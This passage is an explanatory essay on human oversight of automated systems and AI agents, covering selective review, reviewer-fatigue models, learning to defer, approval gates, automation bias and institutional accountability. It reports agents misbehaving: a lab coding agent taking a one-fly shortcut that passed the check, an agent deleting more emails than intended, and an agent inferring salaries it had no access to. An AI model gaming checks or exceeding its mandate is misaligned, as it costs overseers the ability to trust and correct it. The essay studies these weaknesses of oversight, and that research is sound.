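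These figures hold only if somebody can tell the 30 cases from the 120 before knowing the outcomes. People may present a hunch as a fact to get it past the rule. Requiring a supervisor's approval is one check, and it doesn't have to suppress good judgment. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which child welfare hotline workers needed such approval to override a risk score, yet were still less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. But they also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

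The override records that the EDPS recommends would show an organisation which kind of operator it has, especially if they included the reason for each override. Grove and Meehl also suggest adding the facts people cite in such reasons to the formula. For example, if suppliers often phone the clerk to withdraw an invoice, the company could let them withdraw it electronically, and the system would stop proposing to pay it.

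## The case for reviewing only the actions that matter most

The invoice clerk needs ninety seconds to check a payment properly, so she can check 320 in an eight-hour day, but her queue holds 1,000. Advocates of selective review start from this shortage of attention. A reviewer who spends the morning on routine payments has less attention left for the one that could do serious damage, so they would show people only the actions that are irreversible, high in impact or uncertain, and let the rest proceed.

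The number of errors she catches depends largely on which 320 payments she reviews. If she picks them at random, about three of the ten wrong payments will be among them, and she will catch about two. If software can rank the payments so that nine of the wrong ones fall in her 320, she will catch about six. To do as well by reviewing all 1,000, she would have to catch 63% of the errors while spending 29 seconds on each payment.

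Several technology companies took this position in March 2026, when they replied to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). NIST, the US standards agency, wanted advice on securing AI agents, which are software systems that choose and carry out actions. Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, warned of "consent fatigue". When an agent takes hundreds of actions in a session, users start clicking through the approval prompts out of habit, and the prompts stop working as a check. The AI search company Perplexity proposed in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that users choose a risk threshold and that the agent ask for confirmation only above it. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent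 Systems*, a summary of more than 80 replies, list ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta as also wanting human review to depend on the stakes. Docusign gave the example of a $1 million renewal that goes through without a checkpoint.

Some of these companies sell agents, which are worth more to customers if they interrupt less. Anthropic is fairly open about this and says that people who had to approve every action might as well do the task themselves. It would still keep approval of individual actions where that proves useful.

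### Choosing what a person sees

The inequality for when review pays can also rank actions. The value of reviewing a single action is

v = p·s·M − (1−p)·f·F − c

where p is now the chance that this particular action is wrong, and the other symbols mean what they did before. The clerk should start with the highest v and work down until she runs out of time or v falls to zero.

Suppose one payment is for $50,000 and has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and another is for $60 and has a 20% chance. If a wrong payment loses the whole amount, reviewing the first is worth about $174 and reviewing the second about $7. Ranking by uncertainty alone would put the $60 payment first. If the clerk has time for only one more check and a needless request directs her to the $60 payment, the company loses about $167 compared with checking the $50,000 one, although her time costs only $1 either way. Reversibility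 also matters because a company that can recall a wrong payment the next morning has a lower M, the loss from a missed error.

Few organisations can estimate these quantities for every action, so they use cruder rules. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an "approval gate" that classifies actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they would do if they were wrong. The gate first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then approves anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest, including actions nobody thought to list, to a person. For the clerk, the first list might contain payments to a bank account that the supplier has never used, and the second might contain her standing permission for invoices under $200. The order is sensible because the gate then blocks a $150 invoice with a strange bank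 account even though the amount is small.

An agent can also ask for help when it is unsure. Anthropic trains Claude to do this, and reports that Claude stops to ask what the user wants in 16.4% of turns on very complex tasks, over double the figure for the simplest tasks. This rate doesn't show whether Claude asks at the right moments, and Anthropic concedes that it may ask at the wrong ones. Anthropic also suggests having people review a plan before the agent starts. Claude Code, its programming agent, has a mode in which the agent can only read files until it has presented a plan. Reading one plan may be a better use of attention than answering fifty prompts, provided the plan is short enough that people read it.

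### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan's simulation puts numbers on the claim that too many requests make oversight worse. It uses 125 actions that a programming agent might propose, such as installing a package or deploying software to a test server. Turan labelled 42 of them as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups, 83 actions in all, as dangerous. The model has four steps:

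1. Software gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules score the clear cases, and a language model scores the others.
2. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead. The others go to a reviewer.
3. The reviewer's reliability, meaning her chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on l, the number of reviews she has done:

r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, l − C))

4. A dangerous action below the threshold always gets through. One that reaches the reviewer gets through with probability 1 − r(l).

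C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews she can do before she starts to tire. Each further review lowers her reliability by two percentage points until it reaches 0.2. With a capacity of 25, she is perfectly reliable up to the 25th review. At the 50th her reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, and from the 65th onward it is 0.2, so she stops one dangerous action in five.

Turan then varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

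| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the difference is about 12 dangerous actions out of 83. She reviews the last 60 actions with a reliability of 0.2 when she sees all 125, but only the last 15 at that reliability when she sees 80 (64%). The best review rate is still well above her capacity, because a dangerous action below the threshold always gets through, while even an exhausted reviewer stops a few.

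If reviewers don't tire, results from the same software don't support selective review. When Turan assumed a perfect reviewer and penalized a missed dangerous action 5 or 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything. The risk scores separated dangerous actions from safe ones so poorly that a threshold low enough to catch every dangerous action also sent nearly all the safe ones to the reviewer.

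But the scores have to be better than chance. If the software picked 80 of the 125 actions for review at random, and the actions arrived in random order, the formula implies that a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would let through about 59% of the dangerous ones on average, counting those she never saw. If she reviewed everything, about 52% would get through. (Turan's 57% for full escalation is higher, presumably because many of the dangerous actions came late in the set.) Even a tired reviewer catches some dangerous actions, so showing her fewer actions helps only if the software removes mostly safe ones.

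Someone who favours universal approval could answer that the employer should hire a second reviewer. On the same assumptions, two fresh reviewers who split all 125 actions would let through about 23% of the dangerous ones, compared with 42% for one reviewer at the best escalation rate, though they would do 125 reviews in total instead of 80. The model therefore makes a stronger case for selective review when the employer cannot or will not pay for more reviewing.

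None of this is evidence about real people, because Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to anyone's behaviour, and says that the advantage of escalating less follows directly from that assumption. The modelled reviewer also starts out perfectly reliable, which no real reviewer is, and never recovers from fatigue. The 125 actions are deliberately difficult, and two-thirds of them are dangerous, compared with 1% of the clerk's payments. Experiments with human reviewers are needed to measure how quickly their scrutiny declines in practice.

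Even the label "dangerous" is open to dispute. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this, but if they disagree widely, whoever sets the threshold is choosing how much risk to take as well as how to use reviewers' attention. Turan limits the argument to judgments like these. Where the correct answer eventually becomes known, as with bank fraud, Turan would compare both the person and the software with it and use whichever is more accurate.

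### Learning to defer

Computer scientists were working on which cases to send to people long before there were AI agents. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trace the simplest approach to Chow's work in 1970. In this approach, called rejection learning, software declines to decide when it is too uncertain. In 2018 Madras and colleagues objected that this ignores how well the person would do. They proposed learning to defer, in which the system learns from past cases when a person is more likely to be right. In its basic form, the rule is to send a case to a person if

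P(person is right | case) > P(software is right | case)

Suppose an invoice is so smudged that the software has a 60% chance of reading it correctly and the clerk has a 55% chance. Rejection learning would probably send it to her, and she would do slightly worse. Another invoice includes a discount that she negotiated herself. The software is 90% likely to be right about it and she is 99% likely, so learning to defer would send her that one. The software's uncertainty is therefore an incomplete test for selective review, since some actions are just as hard for the reviewer.

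The basic rule doesn't limit workload, so if one analyst is better than the software and all her colleagues, it sends her every case. Alves and colleagues built a method called DeCCaF that limits each person's workload and treats some errors as worse than others. One model estimates the chance that a bank account application is fraudulent, and a second estimates each analyst's chance of judging that application correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch at once, so that a good analyst's limited time goes to the cases where her review helps most.

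In tests with nine simulated fraud analysts, assigning cases this way lowered the average cost of errors by 8.4%. But when a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a false alarm, the predictions of which analysts would be right were worse than chance. The analysts also saw only applications that another model had already flagged, as is common in fraud work, so better assignment could not catch fraud which that model had missed.

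DeCCaF assumes that an analyst performs equally well all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases, more than three times the usual 50. In their method, FALCON, a simulated expert improves during a short warm-up and then declines as the workload grows. One example expert starts at 90% accuracy, reaches 100% and eventually falls to 70%. FALCON counts the images it has sent to the expert and learns when to send another, within a fixed budget. Across four sets of images, it was generally more accurate than four methods that assume a constant expert, including with fatigue patterns absent from its training.

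The experts here were also simulated, and their chance of error depended only on how tired they were. A real radiologist finds some images harder than others, and the software may be more likely to get those same images wrong. Zhang and colleagues also have the AI take over at the end of a long session because the expert is exhausted. That is reasonable if every image needs an immediate answer, but if the clerk has a doubtful $50,000 payment at six in the evening, it would usually be better to leave it until morning.

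### The actions nobody sees

The main objection to selective review is that a person or a system must first judge which actions matter, and reviewers never see any that are wrongly judged routine. When every action needs approval, even a careless clerk has a chance to notice a bad payment.

Suppose the company uses the flagging software described earlier, which flags nine of the ten wrong invoices and 5% of the right ones. Reviewing all 1,000 payments saves about $2,100. Reviewing only the 59 or so flagged ones takes the clerk an hour and a half and saves about $3,070. She catches slightly fewer errors, which costs the company $350, but it avoids about $1,300 in wages and needless rejections. If the software flags fewer than about 62% of the wrong invoices, the company would save more by having her review everything, assuming she can keep up her catch rate for 25 hours. The company cannot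 tell from the flagged invoices alone whether the software meets that threshold.

The software's mistakes in proposing actions and in scoring their risk may also be related. If it fails to recognise a duplicate invoice and proposes paying it again, the duplication will not raise the second payment's risk score. A separate program might do better if it does not rely on the same faulty records.

Huang and Zhou call the classifier's accuracy critical, and add that broad categories block many safe actions, while very fine ones take work to maintain. Anthropic acknowledges that no method of flagging irreversible or high-impact actions is fully reliable on its own. Developers can train an agent's model to recognise such actions, include a separate classifier in the product, or mark a tool as destructive in its description. But whether an action has serious consequences often depends on circumstances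 that the model has no information about.

Some harm isn't visible in any single action. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of an agent that has no access to the personnel system but works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters it may read. A gate that checks one action at a time would classify each step as routine. In another of its examples, a user asks an agent to delete the past month's emails and everything from a certain person. The user means only that person's emails from the past month, but the agent deletes all of the month's emails and all of that person's emails. The deletion might well get flagged, but the reviewer would need to know what the user meant.

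Perplexity suggests that agents could learn from users' past approvals when to ask. This would tailor the selection to each user, but wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate. If the clerk has been approving payments without reading them, the software will learn from her record that she never objects, and it will ask her less often.

### Sampling, limits and undoing

One reply is to check some routine actions at random. This would show how many errors the selection misses, but it is a poor way to stop individual errors. In the clerk's queue, about 941 payments go unflagged and one of them is wrong. A random sample of 100 has about an 11% chance of including the wrong payment, and the clerk would still have to notice the error.

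Sampling is more useful for measuring the error rate over time. If the clerk checks n unflagged payments at random and finds no errors, the company can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n, provided she would have noticed any error in the sample. To show that fewer than one payment in 1,000 is wrong, she would need 3,000 clean checks, which take 75 hours. She could spread them over a few months, but the estimate will be out of date if the software changes in the meantime. Planting known errors among the unflagged payments would test whether she notices them.

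Perplexity proposes periodic summaries of what an agent has done, the risks involved and the rules it applied. Reading a summary takes less time than checking a sample of actions. But if the summary relies on the same risk scores used to select actions for review, it will describe a misjudged action as routine, and the action will have taken effect before anyone reads about it.

A stronger reply is to limit the damage that unseen actions can do. Anthropic argues that organisations should ask how much harm an agent could cause if it failed, since no model will be perfectly robust. An agent that makes payments does not necessarily need to be able to pay any recipient it chooses. Huang and Zhou describe nested limits that start with an isolated environment for the program, then restrict its access to files and the network, and then cap its requests and spending. Perplexity would enforce at least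 some limits with ordinary code that blocks forbidden actions regardless of the language model's output.

These limits are attractive because nobody has to recognise a bad action. If the company lets the system pay only suppliers' existing bank accounts, and no more than $5,000 a day without review, it can lose at most $5,000 a day through payments nobody has seen. But the system can also do less unaided. On a busy day it may reach the cap by ten in the morning and send the clerk everything after that, including hundreds of routine invoices. Caps are also easier to set for money than for other kinds of harm. A benefits office can limit how many claims its software refuses each day, but one wrong refusal may still leave a family unable to pay its rent.

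Organisations can also make more actions reversible. The company could schedule each unreviewed payment for the following day, so that the clerk can cancel it, or have the software archive old files instead of deleting them. A mistake then does less harm, and fewer actions need approval in advance. However, someone has to notice the mistake while there is still time to undo it. A supplier will probably phone within a week about a missing payment but may never report a duplicate.

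## The case for making institutions responsible for oversight

If a $50,000 duplicate payment goes out, the log will show the clerk's name, whether she checks every payment, rarely overrides the software or sees only flagged invoices. Yet other people chose the software and decided that she could handle 1,000 payments a day. Supporters of making institutions responsible argue that these decisions largely determine whether she can catch errors, so the people who make them should have to show that the oversight works and answer for it when it fails.

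### Rules that ask too much of reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on how people should oversee algorithms in government. Twenty of them restrict fully automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to disagree with the algorithm, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

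Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding an employee who approves whatever the software recommends. Discretion helps only if officials know when to disagree with the software, and on Green's reading of the evidence they usually don't. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Policies that require meaningful involvement typically ask that reviewers be able to override the system, understand it and avoid depending on it. But judges can already override risk scores, explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and automation bias persists even after training. Green acknowledges a counterexample in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

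Green's second criticism is that a promise of human oversight makes a flawed system easier to adopt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of another arrest, in sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence of a defendant named Loomis on the grounds that he would have received the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it has to be good enough to do so, so the court should have looked harder at the tool's quality instead of relying on judges' discretion.

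Better reviewers would not fully answer this criticism. If a city uses facial recognition to track people who have done nothing wrong, a reviewer who corrects every false match makes the surveillance more accurate and harder to oppose.

Human oversight also gives institutions someone to blame. Detroit police arrested a man solely because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. But the chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors had far more say over its use than the detective did.

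### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure that he or she had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, and the automated system shut down the reactor as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, so cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because a worker had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level, so they had to infer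 it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that clogged, and had told workers to save time and money by taking shortcuts when testing valves. Less than two weeks after the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish observes that "human error" in such reports generally refers to operators' errors and excludes designers' errors.

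Certification can have a similar effect. An autopilot meets its standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot that disengaged on the Air France flight over the Atlantic had not malfunctioned, and much of the news coverage focused on the pilots.

Elish's evidence is a close reading of a few accidents and their press coverage. It shows how the wrong person can be blamed, but not how often this happens. In her counterexample, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. An organisation that investigates before it blames anyone may therefore be more likely to blame the right party.

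### Justify first, then ask the public

Green would require agencies to pass two stages before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. In the first, the agency writes a report justifying the system. Green would rule out some uses entirely, including police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency considers how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. To count as trustworthy, an algorithm must have passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on the task in question, with stricter tests for higher stakes, and outsiders must be able to inspect its code and training data.

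| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

Matching an invoice to a purchase order takes little discretion, so a well-tested system could do most of it alone. Green warns that too much human involvement in such decisions could make them worse, as advocates of fewer overrides also argue. Deciding whether a family in hardship should keep its benefits takes a lot of discretion, and Green would leave that decision to people unless research showed that the algorithm helped them make it.

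If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that they do so effectively. Developers would first test the arrangement on lay people in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then on the professionals who would use it. The agency could adopt the system only if these tests suggested that decisions would improve and that people could do the oversight expected of them. It would then keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. If the clerk's employer followed this procedure, it would have to measure her catch rate on a realistic queue before installing the software.

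In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and waits for approval. A city department could seek the city council's approval, as departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must do under a 2018 ordinance before they use surveillance technology. A state or federal agency could publish its proposal, invite comments and explain how its final decision accounts for them. Front-line staff would still be accountable for their work, but less so if the agency had given them a task people could not reasonably do.

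Green has tested part of the argument. In a 2019 experiment with Chen, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes, participants decided pretrial cases with and without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. Green's article proposes the two-stage procedure but reports no trial of it.

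Its burden of proof is demanding but reasonable. In *Nirvana AI Governance*, Zhang (2025) argues that an AI system's unreliability is not enough to justify human oversight, because the person might not improve the outcome. Green's tests would settle that question case by case. But if an agency's staff make more mistakes than a trustworthy algorithm would, as Grove and Meehl's evidence suggests they sometimes will, those mistakes will continue during the tests.

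### Overseeing AI agents

Green wrote mainly about algorithms that produce a score or a recommendation. An AI agent may take dozens of steps to reach a result, and its user may have to check all of them. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, give the example of five agents working together to find which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words.

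Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers were testing how well coding agents did ordinary lab work. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The accepted method is to calculate the averages for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly's data to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they retraced the agent's steps. Similarly, an invoice agent that copied last month's total would look reliable until the supplier changed its prices.

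The lead researcher described another error that is easy to miss because the code still runs and the graph still looks plausible. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that overlooks the difference when moving data between the two programming languages can attach every label to the wrong video frame.

From cases like these, Passi and Singh conclude that overseers need to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, control it, and intervene in time. In the systems they observed, builders tended to provide ways to intervene, such as approval prompts, but neglected to help overseers understand the system and observe its work, partly because a prompt is easier to build than a usable record of what the agent did. They recommend that builders let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. Organisations that deploy agents should make sure they will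 have access to the relevant logs before adopting a system, and should specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or demand a rerun.

The fieldwork is good evidence that a correct answer can hide a bad method. But these researchers were looking for failures and had the expertise to recognise them, so it cannot show how often ordinary users miss such errors. Passi and Singh did not test whether their recommendations would help.

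Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand a task to an agent practise it less, so their skill declines. They also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening at the moment, which leaves them badly prepared for the rare case that needs them. Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, later agents will learn to sound confident.

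Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to add deliberate friction. For example, an agent could ask users for their own view first, or ask them at a high-stakes step what evidence would change their minds. To support situation awareness, the interface could direct users' attention to the details that matter and help them catch up when they return to a task. They also favour batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together, because related actions are easier to judge side by side.

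They propose that employers deploying AI rotate staff between tasks, enforce breaks, and train people to recognise both typical AI errors and their own fatigue. Staff would also regularly do the underlying work without AI. For example, the clerk might process one afternoon's invoices by hand each month. This would take extra time but keep her familiar with what a normal invoice looks like.

This position paper reports no trial of these measures. Earlier research supports some of them. Green, for example, cites studies in which people worked better with an algorithm when they made a preliminary decision first. Other measures are new, such as tracking whether reviewers stop asking for more information as the stakes rise. The evidence that AI use erodes overseers' skills is also at an early stage, and includes users' self-reports and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with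 a language model. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer that used the data to discipline tired staff would create the moral crumple zone that Elish warns about.

### Whether institutions would do better

Institutions can rubber-stamp decisions too. A council can approve a long technical report without reading it as easily as a clerk can approve a batch without checking it, and an agency that wants a system has an incentive to write a favourable report. In the Robodebt scheme, managers set the targets that discouraged proper review.

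Defenders can reply that a published report at least gives outsiders something to challenge, and that public review sometimes ends in refusal. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, Amsterdam piloted an algorithm, Smart Check, from April to July 2023. It used 15 data points to select welfare applications for investigation, and an employee then checked the result. The city had already found bias in testing and revised the model, but the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that some bias remained in the live pilot, including against women. According to a project overview on openresearch.amsterdam, two political parties asked for an extra session on how the algorithm worked and had performed. Council members then agreed to end the project.

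The case is encouraging, but the council endorsed a decision that the responsible alderman had already made. A system that officials wanted to keep would be a harder test. Approval before deployment also has limits, since Amsterdam's earlier tests and revisions had not removed the bias.

Another difficulty is that people who supervise a system only through its overall performance notice harm to individuals late, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns. Suppose software that decides 1,000 benefit claims a week starts getting 2% of them wrong instead of 1%. Over four weeks, an office that rechecks 100 random claims a week would expect to find eight errors instead of four, which is roughly when the rise becomes hard to attribute to chance. By then, about 40 additional claimants have received a wrong decision. They could ask for a human review, but Green points out that many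 people don't know how to ask or can't afford to. His better answer is that people should keep making the decisions in which individual circumstances matter most. For more routine decisions, monitoring under his approach will still find some errors only after they have done harm.

Finally, someone must be able to stop a system that is going wrong, as advocates of institutional responsibility generally agree. Green rejects simply removing human oversight, and *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the EU's AI Act, calls oversight a necessary safeguard even though it criticises the assumptions behind the law. Stopping a system is also easier than approving every action. If three suppliers report duplicate payments in one morning, the clerk can halt the software without having caught any duplicates herself. However, Passi and Singh warn that a pause button is little use to someone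 who cannot tell when to press it, and that organisations may simply declare a nearby employee "in charge". The clerk would need access to the records and the "stop-the-line" authority that the EDPS recommends.

Even a well-run institution may not be able to stop everything that matters. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that agents from different organisations can interact in ways that no single organisation can control. If the company's payment agent dealt directly with a supplier's invoicing agent, the company could halt its own agent but not the supplier's. The firms would have to agree beforehand on who could suspend the exchange and who would pay to fix mistakes.

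## Whether reviewers notice wrong actions

A stop button or approval screen helps only if the person using it notices that something is wrong. On the original figures, the invoice clerk has to catch at least 28% of wrong payments for her review to cover its cost. In studies where researchers planted errors for people to find while supervising automated systems, catch rates ranged from under 14% to about 60%. Much of the difference seems to depend on what the reviewer knows and how often errors occur.

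### Automation bias and complacency

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flight simulation. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that needed a response. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong response to six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

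Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. When the aid recommended the wrong response, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the correct information was on the screen. Skitka calls missing an event an omission error and following a wrong recommendation a commission error.

The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. But if mistakes on those 12 events had each done twice as much harm as mistakes on the other 88, the students would have been better off without the aid.

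The students who used the aid may have missed events because other tasks competed for their attention. Too high an opinion of the aid doesn't explain the misses, because it announced 94% of events and they guessed, on average, that it announced about 81%. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. They found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Skitka's students had to keep hold of the joystick, and a clerk who answers the phone while approving payments is in much the same position. This supports the EDPS's advice that reviewers should have no other duties during oversight work.

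Reviewers may also notice fewer errors when they see the system's answer before forming their own. Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. They see its assessment first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that they agree with the system 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are right. The paper suggests that officials anchor on the system's assessment because they never state a judgment of their own. However, an agreement rate alone does not show how many of the wrong assessments they caught.

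### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Reliable automation makes few errors for reviewers to find. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* summarises research showing that people cannot sustain attention efficiently for hours, and that they become worse at detecting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them. Operators of systems that almost never fail also tend to underestimate the chance of failure.

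Even a reviewer whose attention never slips may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Suppose the clerk wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a missed error and a false override as equally bad. In signal detection theory, her best criterion and the catch rate that results are

criterion = ln[(1 − p)/p] ÷ d′

catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − criterion)

where p is the error rate, d′ is her sensitivity, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Let her d′ be 2, the same as that of the suspicious and lenient clerks. If half the payments are wrong, her best criterion is 0 and she catches 84% of the errors. If 1% are wrong, her best criterion is about 2.3 and she catches only 10%. She is just as good at telling wrong payments from right ones, but she now needs much stronger evidence before rejecting one, because most of the payments that look odd are fine.

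The two kinds of mistake shouldn't count equally for invoices, because a missed error costs $500 and a needless rejection costs $20. Multiplying (1 − p)/p by 20/500 before taking the logarithm accounts for this difference. Her best criterion then falls to about 0.7, which raises her catch rate to 62% but also leads her to reject about 45 sound payments. An employer can therefore change a reviewer's catch rate without changing her skill. If her manager complains about every delayed payment but never hears about the duplicates, she will probably learn to let doubtful payments through.

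### Repeated requests

Approval fatigue adds to these problems. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they scrutinised an agent less the longer they worked with it. They approved familiar prompts without much thought, and sometimes didn't check at all when a deadline was close. The paper warns that a long run of approvals may reflect tiredness, hurry or habit rather than growing trust in the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to a warning the more often they saw it. It adds that little is known about whether developers who check an agent's code carefully are equally careful about the actions it asks to take.

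When reviewers miss a wrong action, it is difficult to tell whether they were fatigued or lacked useful information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed a command instead of what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code inside the script to run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that prompts to approve a single command, the most common kind in commercial products, tend to give users the least information. Many show only the raw command on one line, which may not tell even a rested reviewer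 what she needs to know.

### Losing the skill to check

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers install automation because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it works properly. The operator also loses the practice she will need when the automation fails, because it handles the routine work.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives this argument some support. In this experiment, 36 people each completed six small programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 such tasks with a recorded result (39%). Beginners did so 17% of the time, intermediate programmers 39%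 and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Programming skill appears to help people oversee a programming agent, but people who delegate their programming get less practice at it. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill.

The participants usually did not realise that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they are would be a poor way to find their mistakes. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of that difference must be the time it took to fix the defect. The participants who succeeded also spent a larger share of their time not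 typing, perhaps because they were reading, so keyboard activity could mislead an employer who used it to judge reviewers.

An obvious failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the checks had visibly failed in the task just before, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These samples are too small to show how quickly vigilance fades, but they suggest that employers who plant known errors to keep reviewers alert may have to do so often. Feedback may also help. The share of hidden defects participants resolved rose from 28% to 51% after they saw how their first three solutions had done, although practice could explain some of the improvement.

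### Pilots who had to give consent

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether people notice problems when automation needs their permission to act. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic control instructions on where and how high to fly. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene.

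There were two main kinds of conflict, which the researchers had defined in an earlier paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999). In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break another restriction on the flight or be impossible to follow, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is acceptable but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't expect or want, perhaps by doing too little or too much.

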